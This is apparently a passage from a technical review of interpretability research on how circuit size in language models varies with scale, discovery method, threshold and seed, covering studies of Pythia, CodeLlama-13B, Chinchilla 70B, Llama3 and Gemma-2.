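The circuits capture most of what the models use for the task. In the four larger models, which copy the right word at least 92.9% of the time, each circuit recovers at least 80% of the model's accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ablated the circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than 0.5% for the other six. Pythia-70m is again a poor case because it only partly does the task, with accuracy ranging from 30% on rare words to 67% on very common ones.

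ACDC's copying circuit in Pythia-70m has 436 edges. Tigges and colleagues initially searched only up to 66 edges for this model, and a search confined to that range could not have returned that circuit.

### Parameters, graph size or threshold?

As parameter count grows, the number of edges kept rises from 436 to 3,465 over the three smallest models, drops to 941 in Pythia-1b, and rises again to 2,095 in Pythia-1.4b. Across the five models, the number of edges kept has a correlation of only 0.18 with parameter count, but 0.89 with the number of edges in the graph. Pythia-1b's circuit has fewer edges than Pythia-410m's but takes up a larger share of its graph, which Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute to Pythia-1b having fewer layers and heads.

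The choice of threshold could account for the whole drop in circuit size from Pythia-410m to Pythia-1b, although the drop seems to show that circuit size follows the size of the graph rather than the number of parameters. The threshold for Pythia-1b is about six times as high as the one for Pythia-410m, two steps apart on the scale that Bayat Makou and colleagues searched. One step can double or triple a circuit's size, so two steps could change it by a factor of four to nine, and the circuit in Pythia-410m is only 3.7 times as large as the one in Pythia-1b.

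Of the five models, the two with the highest threshold have the smallest circuits, the two with the middle threshold have the next smallest, and the one with the lowest threshold has the largest. Comparing models within the two pairs that share a threshold is a fairer test.

| | Pythia-70m to Pythia-1b | Pythia-160m to Pythia-1.4b |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold τ | 0.00158 | 0.00063 |
| Growth in parameters | 14× | 9× |
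| Growth in heads | 2.7× | 2.7× |
| Growth in graph edges | 7.6× | 7.0× |
| Growth in circuit edges | 2.2× | 1.5× |
| Change in KL divergence | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.28 to 0.50 |

In both pairs, the larger model's circuit has more edges but takes up a smaller share of the model's graph. The number of circuit edges also grows more slowly than the number of heads. The second pair is more reliable evidence because both of its models can do the task.

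However, the circuits in each pair are not equally faithful, because divergence is much higher in the larger model. Lowering the divergence of Pythia-1.4b's circuit to Pythia-160m's 0.28 would most likely require putting some edges back, so at equal divergence it would probably be more than 1.5 times as large as Pythia-160m's, by an unknown amount. Even equal divergence might not mean equal quality, because the divergence from corrupting everything can differ between models and the raw figures do not adjust for this.

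The two pairs aren't enough to determine which property of the larger models makes their circuits bigger, because parameters, heads and graph edges all increase together. Pythia-160m and Pythia-1b have graphs of similar size, but Pythia-1b's circuit is 33% smaller. This comparison gives no sign that parameters alone make a circuit grow, but the larger model's higher threshold is enough to explain the gap, as it is for Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b.

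Bayat Makou and colleagues already have most of the data for a better comparison, because they recorded circuit size and divergence at several settings in every model while searching for a threshold. Comparing the models' edge counts at the same divergence, say 0.3, would remove the largest source of confusion. If Pythia-410m still needed far more edges than Pythia-1b, the size of the graph would be the likely cause.

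### A claim of similar circuits up to 70 billion parameters

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) appears to offer much broader evidence. It reports circuits for modular arithmetic (adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113). These circuits, made of learned features, grow from 49 nodes in GPT-2 small to 71 in GPT-2 medium and 347 in Llama-70B. The paper also reports that the circuits closely resemble one another, with a similarity of 0.82 between Llama-7B and Llama-70B and 0.68 to 0.73 between families.

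The similarity scores conflict with the reported circuit sizes. Uddin and colleagues define similarity as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges found in either. They list 3,412 edges for Llama-7B and 8,923 for Llama-70B. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, the score would be only 3,412 divided by 8,923, or 0.38. The reported score for factual questions, 0.74, is also too high, because circuits of 4,891 and 9,234 edges could not score above 0.53. Pairing one edge with several others might produce higher scores, but the paper describes no such procedure.

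The sizes are also hard to interpret. Uddin and colleagues measure a circuit's quality by dividing its accuracy by the full model's accuracy, but they don't report the full models' accuracies. GPT-2 small may not be able to do this arithmetic, in which case a score of 0.97 would mean that the circuit keeps 97% of an accuracy close to chance. The quality scores also fall from 0.97 in GPT-2 small to 0.82 in Llama-70B, so the circuit sizes are not compared at equal quality. The method also leaves out attention heads, which the models need to bring the two numbers together.

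Uddin and colleagues also describe a puzzling mechanism, in which features oscillate at frequencies corresponding to the divisors of 113, a prime number whose only divisors are 1 and itself. They offer their code only on request. Because their similarity scores are impossible given their own edge counts, the paper is not usable evidence that circuits keep their form, or grow at any particular rate, as models get larger.

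## How large are the circuits found in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters?

The Pythia comparisons stop at 2.8 billion parameters, but two studies have looked for circuits in much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits of 1,041 and 1,464 edges for evaluating logical expressions in CodeLlama-13B. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla picks a letter in multiple-choice questions. They identified 45 attention heads and MLP layers that account for most of the final step in that choice. Both results amount to less than 1% of the model's graph. Researchers can therefore find small sets of important components at this scale, but each study traces one task in one model, so neither measures how circuit size changes as models grow.

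### How Edge Pruning works

Edge Pruning learns masks on all edges together, which makes it practical for a graph as large as CodeLlama-13B's. The model's weights stay fixed.

With a separate mask on every edge, each part of the model receives a different mixture of earlier outputs, so a single running total no longer works. Edge Pruning therefore stores all the earlier outputs and adds them up separately for each part that receives them. It uses the same sum that researchers use to test a finished circuit, except that each mask can take any value from 0 to 1. At 0.7, for example, the edge carries 70% of the current output and 30% of the corrupted one. Gradient descent needs these intermediate values because it works through small adjustments and can't directly choose between keeping an edge and removing it.

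Every mask must end up as either 0 or 1. To push masks towards those values, the method treats each one as a random draw and learns how high the draws tend to be. It stretches each draw from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. For example, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1.

Each node also has a mask, which multiplies the masks on all its outgoing edges. Bhaskar and colleagues added these masks because it was hard to remove enough edges without them. Switching off one head in the first layer of CodeLlama-13B removes 4,721 edges.

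For CodeLlama-13B, the target in the sparsity penalty rose to 1.2, which would mean removing 120% of the edges. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend an unreachable target because it keeps up the pressure to remove edges. The circuit sizes they report for this model therefore depend on how that pressure balanced against the aim of a low KL divergence when the run ended. A longer run or a different penalty might have given different sizes.

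In the last step, the method rounds the masks. It uses their average as the share to keep, then searches for the cut-off that keeps exactly that share. Masks above the cut-off become 1 and the rest become 0. A researcher can also move the cut-off to get a circuit of a chosen size.

### Boolean expressions in CodeLlama-13B

The task is to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True", which is true. Each expression has three to six truth values and up to three levels of brackets. Bhaskar and colleagues prompted the version of CodeLlama-13B trained to follow instructions with either an instruction or three solved examples. They ran Edge Pruning separately for each format to see whether the model uses the same mechanism in both. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 1,120 GPU-hours, compared with about 45 minutes on one GPU for GPT-2 small.

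| | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Exact match, instruction | Exact match, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Each circuit's accuracy is within three percentage points of the full model's on the prompts used to find the circuit. Exact match is a stricter test that measures how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer is right.

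The instruction circuit is 2.75 points less accurate than the model, but it gives a different answer to one expression in ten. If every answer is "True" or "False", the model alone is right on about 6% of the expressions and the circuit alone on about 4%, so these differences mostly cancel out in the accuracy figure. Random guessing would match the model's answers half the time, so 90% agreement is 80% of the way from chance to a perfect match.

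The two circuits share 653 edges, which is 63% of the smaller circuit and 45% of the larger one. Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one edge on average. The shared edges alone perform well above chance in both formats, so Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that much of the mechanism is the same. But removing the unshared edges from the examples circuit lowers its accuracy on prompts with examples from 87.25% to 68.25%.

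The circuit for prompts with examples has 41% more edges, although the model and the task are the same. The additional edges might process the solved examples, but the difference could also come from the search. Bhaskar and colleagues report only one circuit size for each format, so we can't tell how faithfulness changes with size in this model, and reaching 99% agreement might take many more edges.

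Bhaskar and colleagues found the circuit's edges but interpreted only one small region, which consists of two heads. In an expression like "a or b", head 16 in layer 8 attends from "or" to "a". Head 24 in layer 10 attends from "b" to "or", where it reads the first head's output. Together, they may compute the value of the expression.

The same pattern appears when *a* is a long expression in brackets. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that the model starts with a provisional value for the bracketed part and checks it later, which would let it handle several levels of brackets in parallel. They did not test this, and left a full description of the two circuits to future work.

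### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to determine which answer is right and then produce that answer's letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied the second step. They chose six topics from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 16,000 questions, because Chinchilla does particularly well on them. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and ends just before the letter.

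They began by measuring each part's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logits without passing through any later part. For a part with output f(p) on prompt p, this is

Δ = W_U · f(p) / RMS

Here W_U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, and RMS is the root mean square of the final residual vector, which the model uses to scale that vector before applying W_U. They then subtracted the average effect on the four letters from the effect on each letter. If a head raises the logit of A by 2 and the other three by 1 each, the average is 1.25 and the head's net effect on A is 0.75. A head that raises all four equally has a net effect of zero, so the subtraction removes parts of the model that only make it more likely to output a letter, without favoring any of the four.

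In Chinchilla, a few attention heads and MLP layers had fairly large direct effects on the logit of the correct letter, averaged over 128 prompts, and many had small ones. The top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the summed positive effect. The model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP layer, so these 45 are 0.9% of the 5,200 in total. The 80% figure excludes heads and MLP layers that lower the correct letter's logit. It also counts only direct effects, so the top 45 would not necessarily keep 80% of the model's performance if everything else were ablated.

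Lieberum and colleagues used patching to test whether these 45 nodes carry the answer. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the 45 nodes' outputs with those from a second prompt that had a different correct letter. The model then mostly chose the second prompt's letter, recovering most of its usual accuracy.

The 32 heads fall into roughly four types according to where they attend, though the boundaries are not sharp:

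- **Correct letter heads** attend to the label of the right answer and copy that letter to the output.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four labels.
- **Single letter heads** attend mostly to one particular label, whichever answer is right.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens and probably strengthen information that is already there.

Most of the 13 MLP layers are also specialised. Each strongly promotes one or two letters when those letters are right, and does little or even interferes when they aren't. The final stage therefore combines correct letter heads, which carry out a general procedure, with components that work only for particular letters.

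### How far Lieberum and colleagues explained the heads

A head's queries and keys determine where it attends. Lieberum and colleagues collected the queries and keys of the correct letter heads from 1,024 prompts, subtracted their averages, and found the directions in which they varied most. Three directions captured about 65–80% of the variation. When they restricted the queries and keys to those three directions, the heads worked as well as before on the original questions.

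In this small space, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner for the right answer. Four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so we would expect three dimensions if the heads needed to distinguish only four labels.

Lieberum and colleagues then tested whether these dimensions represent a label's position in the list, such as "second item", or the letters themselves. Changing the punctuation or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which measures how little probability the model gives the right letter. The dimensions therefore seem to represent partly the position in the list and partly the familiar labels. A test with the labels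 1 to 4 was less informative, because Chinchilla did poorly on those questions even without compression.

### Why the full Chinchilla circuit is probably larger

The 45 nodes are mainly the final stage of the circuit. The patching experiment inserts their already computed outputs, so it can succeed without identifying the earlier parts that normally produce them. In the test of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, however, the 26 heads had to complete the task with all other heads ablated.

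Lieberum and colleagues traced some of the earlier stages. Three "content gatherer" heads attend to the text of the right answer and pass information to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it to find the label. One content gatherer, head 18 in layer 24, is among the 45 despite its small direct effect. Its total effect, which includes its influence on later heads, is very large. The correct letter heads also depend on a large, scattered set of MLP layers that record which letter each label is. The set differs between these heads.

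The study leaves other stages untraced, including how the model condenses the text of each answer and how the content gatherers identify the correct one. It also excludes, by design, how the model retrieves the knowledge needed to answer. A complete circuit would therefore have more nodes.

A few of the 45 nodes might not belong in the circuit. The two with the largest direct effects have much smaller total effects, perhaps because later parts of the model counteract them. Lieberum and colleagues considered removing nodes with low total effects but decided against it because those effects varied widely between prompts. When the right answer was B, almost all the nodes had a negative total effect, which they could not explain. So 45 is a lower bound only if most of the nodes belong in the circuit. The whole circuit is still probably larger, because the 45 nodes don't include its earlier stages.

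### Circuits in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters

Two studies of slightly smaller models also report the number of heads in a circuit. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B. The researchers replaced the output of one head or MLP layer at a time with its output on a different arithmetic prompt, and kept the parts with the largest effects. The circuit includes all the MLP layers but only six attention heads (20 for multiplication). The heads move information about the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer.

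In those later MLP layers, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) are enough to keep faithfulness high, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation. This circuit therefore has a few dozen parts or several thousand, depending on the unit used to count them.

*A Implies B* (2024) describes a circuit for a logic problem in Gemma-2-9B. A typical prompt contains the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the truth values of A, B and D, and a question about C. The circuit has 13 attention heads in four groups, which locate the relevant rule, move that information to the end of the prompt, find the relevant fact and select the answer. These 13 heads keep 94% of the logit difference when every other head is frozen at its value on a prompt with a question about E. Removing any one group leaves at most 17%. The count excludes the MLP layers, of which only the first had much effect.

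| Source | Model | Task | Method | Unit | Size | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Arithmetic with two numbers | Activation patching | Heads, with all MLP layers kept | 6, or 20 for multiplication | Faithfulness of 0.90–0.98 |
| *A Implies B* | Gemma-2-9B | Logic problem with "or" | Activation patching | Heads, with MLP layers not counted | 13 | 94% of the logit difference |
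| Bhaskar and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | Boolean expressions, instruction | Edge Pruning | Edges | 1,041 | 90% exact match |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B | Boolean expressions, examples | Edge Pruning | Edges | 1,464 | 91.25% exact match |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla 70B | Letter of the right answer | Direct effect, then patching | Heads and MLP layers, mainly in the final stage | 45 | 80% of the summed positive direct effect |

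The table leaves out the Llama circuits from Uddin and colleagues because of the contradictions in their results.

### Why these sizes don't show a trend

The head counts in the table appear to rise with model size, from 6 at 8 billion parameters to 13 at 9 billion and 32 at 70 billion, but differences between tasks could easily produce the whole pattern. For Llama3-8B alone, the count more than triples when the operation changes to multiplication.

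Researchers also can't compare Chinchilla's circuit with one from a smaller Chinchilla model, because the smaller models can't do the task. The 70-billion-parameter model answers 68% of MMLU questions correctly when it has to choose by letter, while the models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters score 26% and 25%, about what guessing would give. The smaller models also fail a version of the task that requires no knowledge, only picking the option that matches a given word. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because they are inherently hard for a smaller network to learn. If so, extra training might produce a smaller model that can do the task, and researchers could compare its circuit with Chinchilla's.

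Comparisons with GPT-2 small are difficult because the studies count different things. The edge version of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and the instruction circuit in CodeLlama-13B both have 1,041 edges, which make up 3.2% of the graph in GPT-2 small and 0.027% in CodeLlama-13B. The equal counts are a coincidence and are not evidence that circuits stay the same size, because researchers traced the first circuit by hand for a task about names, while the second came from an optimisation on logical expressions. Chinchilla's 32 final heads are most comparable to the three name movers in GPT-2 small, since the other 23 heads in that circuit include the earlier stages and the backups.

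The nodes can also differ. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, circuits in models including Llama-3-8B reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes when the search could choose different edges at different prompt positions.

Counts that include whole MLP layers may also include layers that aren't specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, because the circuits shared many MLP layers. If larger models behave similarly, some MLP layers in the arithmetic circuit may be there because the model needs them for almost every task.

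Using the same stopping rule for every model would remove one of these differences. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, choosing for each the smallest circuit it finds that reaches 85% faithfulness. But the four models come from different families, so they differ in training and design as well as size.

Gemma-2 comes closer to a comparison within one family. According to *A Implies B*, the 27-billion-parameter model has the same four groups of heads as the 9-billion-parameter model, plus heads that respond to the words "and" and "or". Its circuit also seems more parallel, with several of the fact-finding heads affecting the output directly instead of through the heads that select the answer. The larger model may use more parts because of its size, or the new heads may reflect a harder task, since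 it had to solve problems with both "and" and "or" while the smaller model's circuit came from "or" problems alone. Running both models on the "or" problems would separate the two explanations.

Arithmetic is another good candidate for comparing circuit size across models. Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, so the task can be studied in two models of one family that differ almost ninefold in size. Comparing their circuit sizes would require plotting faithfulness against the number of heads and neurons for each operation in both models.

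## How much does circuit size vary when the model stays the same?

For one task in one model, the number of edges in a circuit can double or halve depending on how researchers search for it. The discovery method and its threshold make the largest difference. Using new example sentences changes the number of edges much less, although it changes which edges are included. At a shared threshold, the copying circuits grew only 1.5-fold from Pythia-160m to Pythia-1.4b, so a change of method could easily hide growth of that size or make it appear where there is none.

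### Different methods find circuits of different sizes

In GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and with EAP, an earlier form of EAP-IG that takes its gradient at a single point. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges to be as faithful as Edge Pruning, but on a version with one template, Edge Pruning did clearly better only when the circuits were small.

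A smaller circuit could mean that the method removes too much. To check this, Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits were known, because a compiler called Tracr had built them from known programs. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. This is evidence against over-pruning, but compiled models lack the redundancy of trained ones.

The choice of method matters even more for EAP-IG in the Pythia models. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges with EAP-IG on their copying task and kept as many as ACDC had. They then enlarged the circuits until each reached at least half the full model's accuracy.

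| Model | Accuracy of ACDC circuit | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuit of the same size | Size at which EAP-IG reaches half the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42% | 24% | 1.5 × ACDC's |
| Pythia-160m | 92% | 15% | 2 × ACDC's |
| Pythia-410m | 96% | 9% | 3 × ACDC's |
| Pythia-1b | 93% | 6% | 3 × ACDC's |
| Pythia-1.4b | 88% | 2% | 5 × ACDC's |

As models get larger, EAP-IG's circuits of matched size get less accurate, and the number of extra edges EAP-IG needs increases. ACDC's average circuit grows 1.6-fold from Pythia-160m to Pythia-1.4b, from 1,407 edges to 2,277. With EAP-IG and the half-accuracy rule, it would grow fourfold, from about 2,800 edges to about 11,400. The EAP-IG estimates are rough because Bayat Makou and colleagues tried only ten circuit sizes, and Pythia-1.4b needed the largest.

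On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that apparent growth comes from the method. If EAP-IG's ranking is also worse in larger models on Tigges and colleagues' four tasks, their node counts overstate how much the circuits grow.

However, EAP-IG has the best average score of the methods in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which includes IOI in models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the copying task may be unusually hard for it. Running ACDC on Tigges and colleagues' tasks in two or three of their models would show how much of the growth in circuit size remains with a different method.

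### A shared threshold removes much of the difference between models

Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC's threshold for each model from 11 values, each about 2.5 times the next. They also measured the copying circuit one step above and one step below the chosen value. A single step changed the circuit's size by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.8, and the two steps together changed it by a factor of two to three.

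Since all the models use the same 11 values, these extra measurements make it possible to compare all five at one threshold, 0.00063.

| Model | Edges in the graph | Circuit edges at the model's own threshold | Circuit edges at τ = 0.00063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 436 | 590 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 939 | 1,425 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 1,396 | 1,396 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 3,444 | 2,073 |
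| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2,097 | 2,097 |

With each model's own threshold, Pythia-410m's circuit is 3.7 times as large as Pythia-1b's. At the shared threshold it is 1.5 times as large, so the difference in thresholds explains most but not all of the gap. The difference in circuit size between Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b almost disappears at the shared threshold.

The remaining circuit sizes increase with graph size. Pythia-160m and Pythia-1b have graphs of similar size, and their circuits differ in size by 2%, even though Pythia-1b has six times as many parameters. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have identical graphs, and their circuits differ in size by 1%. Pythia-410m has seven times as many graph edges as Pythia-160m, but only 1.5 times as many circuit edges.

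Even with a shared threshold, the circuits may not be equally faithful across models. ACDC was also run on fewer examples in the larger models because GPU memory was limited, with 256 for each of the two smallest models but only 64 for Pythia-1.4b.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a different order when they repeated the extraction on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", which should continue with "are". ACDC used a threshold of 0.00158 and 128 examples for Pythia-160m, Pythia-410m and Pythia-1b. Their circuits average 99, 133 and 151 edges respectively. Circuit size therefore follows parameter count on this task, even though Pythia-1b's graph is an eighth the size of Pythia-410m's. Neither parameter count nor graph size explains the order on both tasks.

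### New words change the edges more than the total

To test how much the inputs matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four groups by how often they occur in Pythia's training text. Words in the rarest group occur about 1 to 4 times per million tokens, and those in the most common group about 54 to 186 times. Each group has 703 lowercase words, matched for length. A fifth condition draws from all four groups in proportion to their frequency. The copying task is the same in every condition.

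For each condition, they drew three fresh samples of words, then built new sequences and extracted a new circuit for each sample. This produced 75 circuits across five models. Extracting the circuits and searching for thresholds took about 736 GPU-hours, which helps explain why most studies extract a circuit only once. Three repeats of a single CodeLlama-13B circuit with Edge Pruning would take over 3,300 GPU-hours.

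In the four larger models, circuits for the rarest words are bigger than those for the most common words, by 9% in Pythia-160m, 21% in Pythia-410m, 14% in Pythia-1b and 27% in Pythia-1.4b. None of these differences is statistically significant after Bayat Makou and colleagues correct for the number of tests, and the pattern does not appear in the agreement task. Even if the pattern is real, the differences are smaller than those caused by moving the threshold by one step.

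Circuit size varies even less when the extraction is repeated with the same word group. The standard deviation across the three extractions is between 1% and 7% of the average size.

The edges themselves are much less stable than the circuit's size. In Pythia-70m, 68–73% of a circuit's edges recur in all three extractions for a word group, compared with only 21–27% in Pythia-1.4b. The Pythia-1.4b circuits average 2,277 edges, but just 350 edges appear in all fifteen of them. Pythia-160m has 531 such edges in circuits that average 1,407. Counting only these shared edges would suggest that the circuit shrinks by a third from Pythia-160m to Pythia-1.4b, whereas the full count grows by 60%.

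The edges common to all five conditions preserve 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b, so they are not a working circuit on their own. The larger model's accuracy depends on many of the edges that vary between conditions.

### Many circuits can do the same job

Two circuits for the same task might contain different edges because the model processes the two sets of inputs differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by running each circuit on the examples used to find the others. Across repeats within a word group, a circuit's accuracy on another sample's examples was 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy on the examples used to find it. Circuits that share as little as a fifth of their edges therefore perform equally well.

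Some edges appear only in the circuits for one word group. On their own, these edges produce no right answers. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raises Pythia-1.4b's accuracy by 76 percentage points on the word group they came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raises it by 1 point. So the extra edges improve accuracy, but by almost the same amount for rare and common words.

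The set of edges found in at least three of the five conditions is probably the best single circuit to describe. In models larger than 70m, this set closes at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five conditions and the full circuit. It contains enough alternative routes to work without the edges specific to one kind of input.

When two edges can each carry the same signal, ACDC can remove one with little effect but then has to keep the other, and a slight change in the examples can decide which one it removes. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery methods sample from a large set of interchangeable subgraphs, and that finding one doesn't identify it as the model's unique mechanism. EAP-IG's scores support this account. A set of its top-ranked edges, equal in size to the circuit, leaves out 59–84% of the edges specific to one word group, compared with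 20–32% of the edges common to all groups.

Their transfer tests can also detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In the six models where direct ablation confirmed that copying and recall used different parts, circuits for one did not transfer to the other. The copying circuits had 73–91 edges and the recall circuits had 29–47. A difference in size can therefore reflect a difference in mechanism, but a transfer test is needed to establish that.

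In toy models, researchers can check every possible circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues did this for small networks trained on Boolean functions, such as "true if exactly one input is true". Each network had several circuits that made no errors, many of which had several valid interpretations. The number of valid explanations rose sharply with network size.

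The falling overlap in Pythia fits that result, but it doesn't prove that larger language models contain more independent routes. Part of the variation is noise in the search, since ACDC can return slightly different edges even with the same settings and random seed. To show that the routes are independent, researchers would have to ablate several circuits in turn and find that the others still work.

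For comparisons of size, the main consequence is that a discovered circuit measures roughly what one route requires, however many routes the model has.

### What the test leaves in place

A circuit's apparent quality also depends on how much of the model researchers keep when they test it. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the circuit's edges and corrupts the rest. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any head or MLP layer that contributes at least one edge. If a circuit uses one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, an edge-level test keeps that one and a source-level test keeps all 100.

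Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the edges common to all five conditions. The source-level score was 22 percentage points higher in Pythia-70m and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4b, at about 97% compared with 12%. The gap is so large because a few edges can connect many parts of the model. In Pythia-1.4b, the discovered circuits have an average of 2.8% of the edges but include 44% of the attention heads, so a source-level test restores a large share of the graph.

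Counting edges while testing faithfulness at the source level could bias a comparison across model sizes. A search that stopped at 80% faithfulness would stop with fewer edges under source-level evaluation, and the gap between the two tests suggests that this reduction would be greater in larger models. The reported number of edges would be too low because the test also relied on edges left out of the count. Studies that count whole heads avoid this mismatch, but their counts can't be used to estimate the number of edges.

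The replacement values matter too. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuits with averages instead of corrupted activations, circuit accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% depending on the model. When they used zeros, accuracy fell close to chance in the larger models. A search that used zeros from the start would probably have to keep more edges to reach the same accuracy.

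### A circuit for one prompt and a circuit for the task

Researchers usually extract one circuit from a whole set of prompts. Li and Subramani instead extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and looked at how much these circuits had in common. They kept a fixed share of the highest-scoring nodes for each prompt, so the prompt circuits were all the same size by design. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appear in at least a chosen share of the prompt circuits.

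The rule for combining prompts can change the size of a task circuit even when the model stays the same. With 10% of nodes kept per prompt, heads and MLP layers that appear for at least half of the prompts cover a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit under EAP-IG. If a node has to appear for every prompt, the average drops to 38.5%. At that average, prompt circuits of 100 nodes would yield a task circuit of about 38.

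Prompts for the same task share almost none of their circuits at the level of individual MLP neurons. Neurons that appear for at least half of the prompts cover a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit, and the overlap is effectively zero at a threshold of 85%. But the few shared neurons are more specific to the task, and ablating them damages that task far more than ablating the neurons shared by another task's prompts.

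Circuits of heads and MLP layers may be stable partly because their nodes are coarse. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and it counts as the same node even though different prompts can use different neurons within it. In the two Gemma-2 models that Li and Subramani tested, more than 93% of the nodes in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP layers.

Changing the scoring method changed these circuits more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a score passed backwards from layer to layer. For the same task, only 23% of the nodes chosen by either method were chosen by both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on the same measure. Two studies of the same task in the same model could therefore report circuits of equal size that contain mostly different nodes.

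### Retraining with a different random seed

Some variation comes from the model itself. A random seed sets the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights, so two models with the same design and training recipe can end up with different internal arrangements. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on IOI in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their seeds. All six models are at least 98.9% accurate.

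They looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. Each test runs the model on one prompt but replaces the outputs of a chosen set of heads, S, with their outputs on a donor prompt that has a different answer. The success rate μ_S is how often the model then gives the donor's answer. A set is sufficient if this rate exceeds a threshold τ, and the circuit size is

M_τ = min { |S| : μ_S > τ }

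where |S| is the number of heads in the set. He and colleagues calculated the success rate on 2,048 pairs of prompts for all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each model. They also checked every single head and every pair among all 144.

GPT-2 small needs three heads. Each of the five other models needs two, and only one pair is sufficient in each. With τ at 0.95, the number of heads needed differs among those five models, and some need three.

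These numbers are far below the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit because the test is much less demanding. As in the Chinchilla patching experiment, the replacement outputs already contain what earlier heads computed. The two or three heads only have to pass this on, and the rest of the model remains active to process it. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads had to do the whole task on their own, and they include backup and negative heads, which a smallest sufficient set doesn't need.

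A count this small is sensitive to the threshold. If the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time, the circuit size at τ = 0.95 is two. If more training lowers that rate to 94.9%, the size becomes at least three, although almost nothing has changed. He and colleagues saw the count in one language model go from two to three and back during the second half of training. They found similar variation in 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. All 30 performed their task perfectly, but ten needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

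Confirming a circuit's size also takes more interventions when the success rate is close to the threshold. The number needed to certify that at most k heads are sufficient grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold. A set that clears the threshold by 1 percentage point needs about 100 times as many interventions as one that clears it by 10 points.

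He and colleagues applied the same approach to two larger instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Both models recalled the tested facts perfectly, and their certified circuits had exactly two and three heads, respectively. Changing the seed alone can change circuit size by one head in models the size of GPT-2 small, so this difference is not evidence that scale affects circuit size.

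## Do backup heads make circuits larger, and more so in larger models?

Backup heads make a circuit larger only if researchers count parts that matter after other parts have failed. Eight of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit are backup heads, so including them enlarges the circuit by 44%, from 18 heads to 26. In the Pythia family, larger models generally have more heads that respond when researchers ablate the heads that copy the name, but the larger models recover less of the loss. None of these comparisons fully isolates model size.

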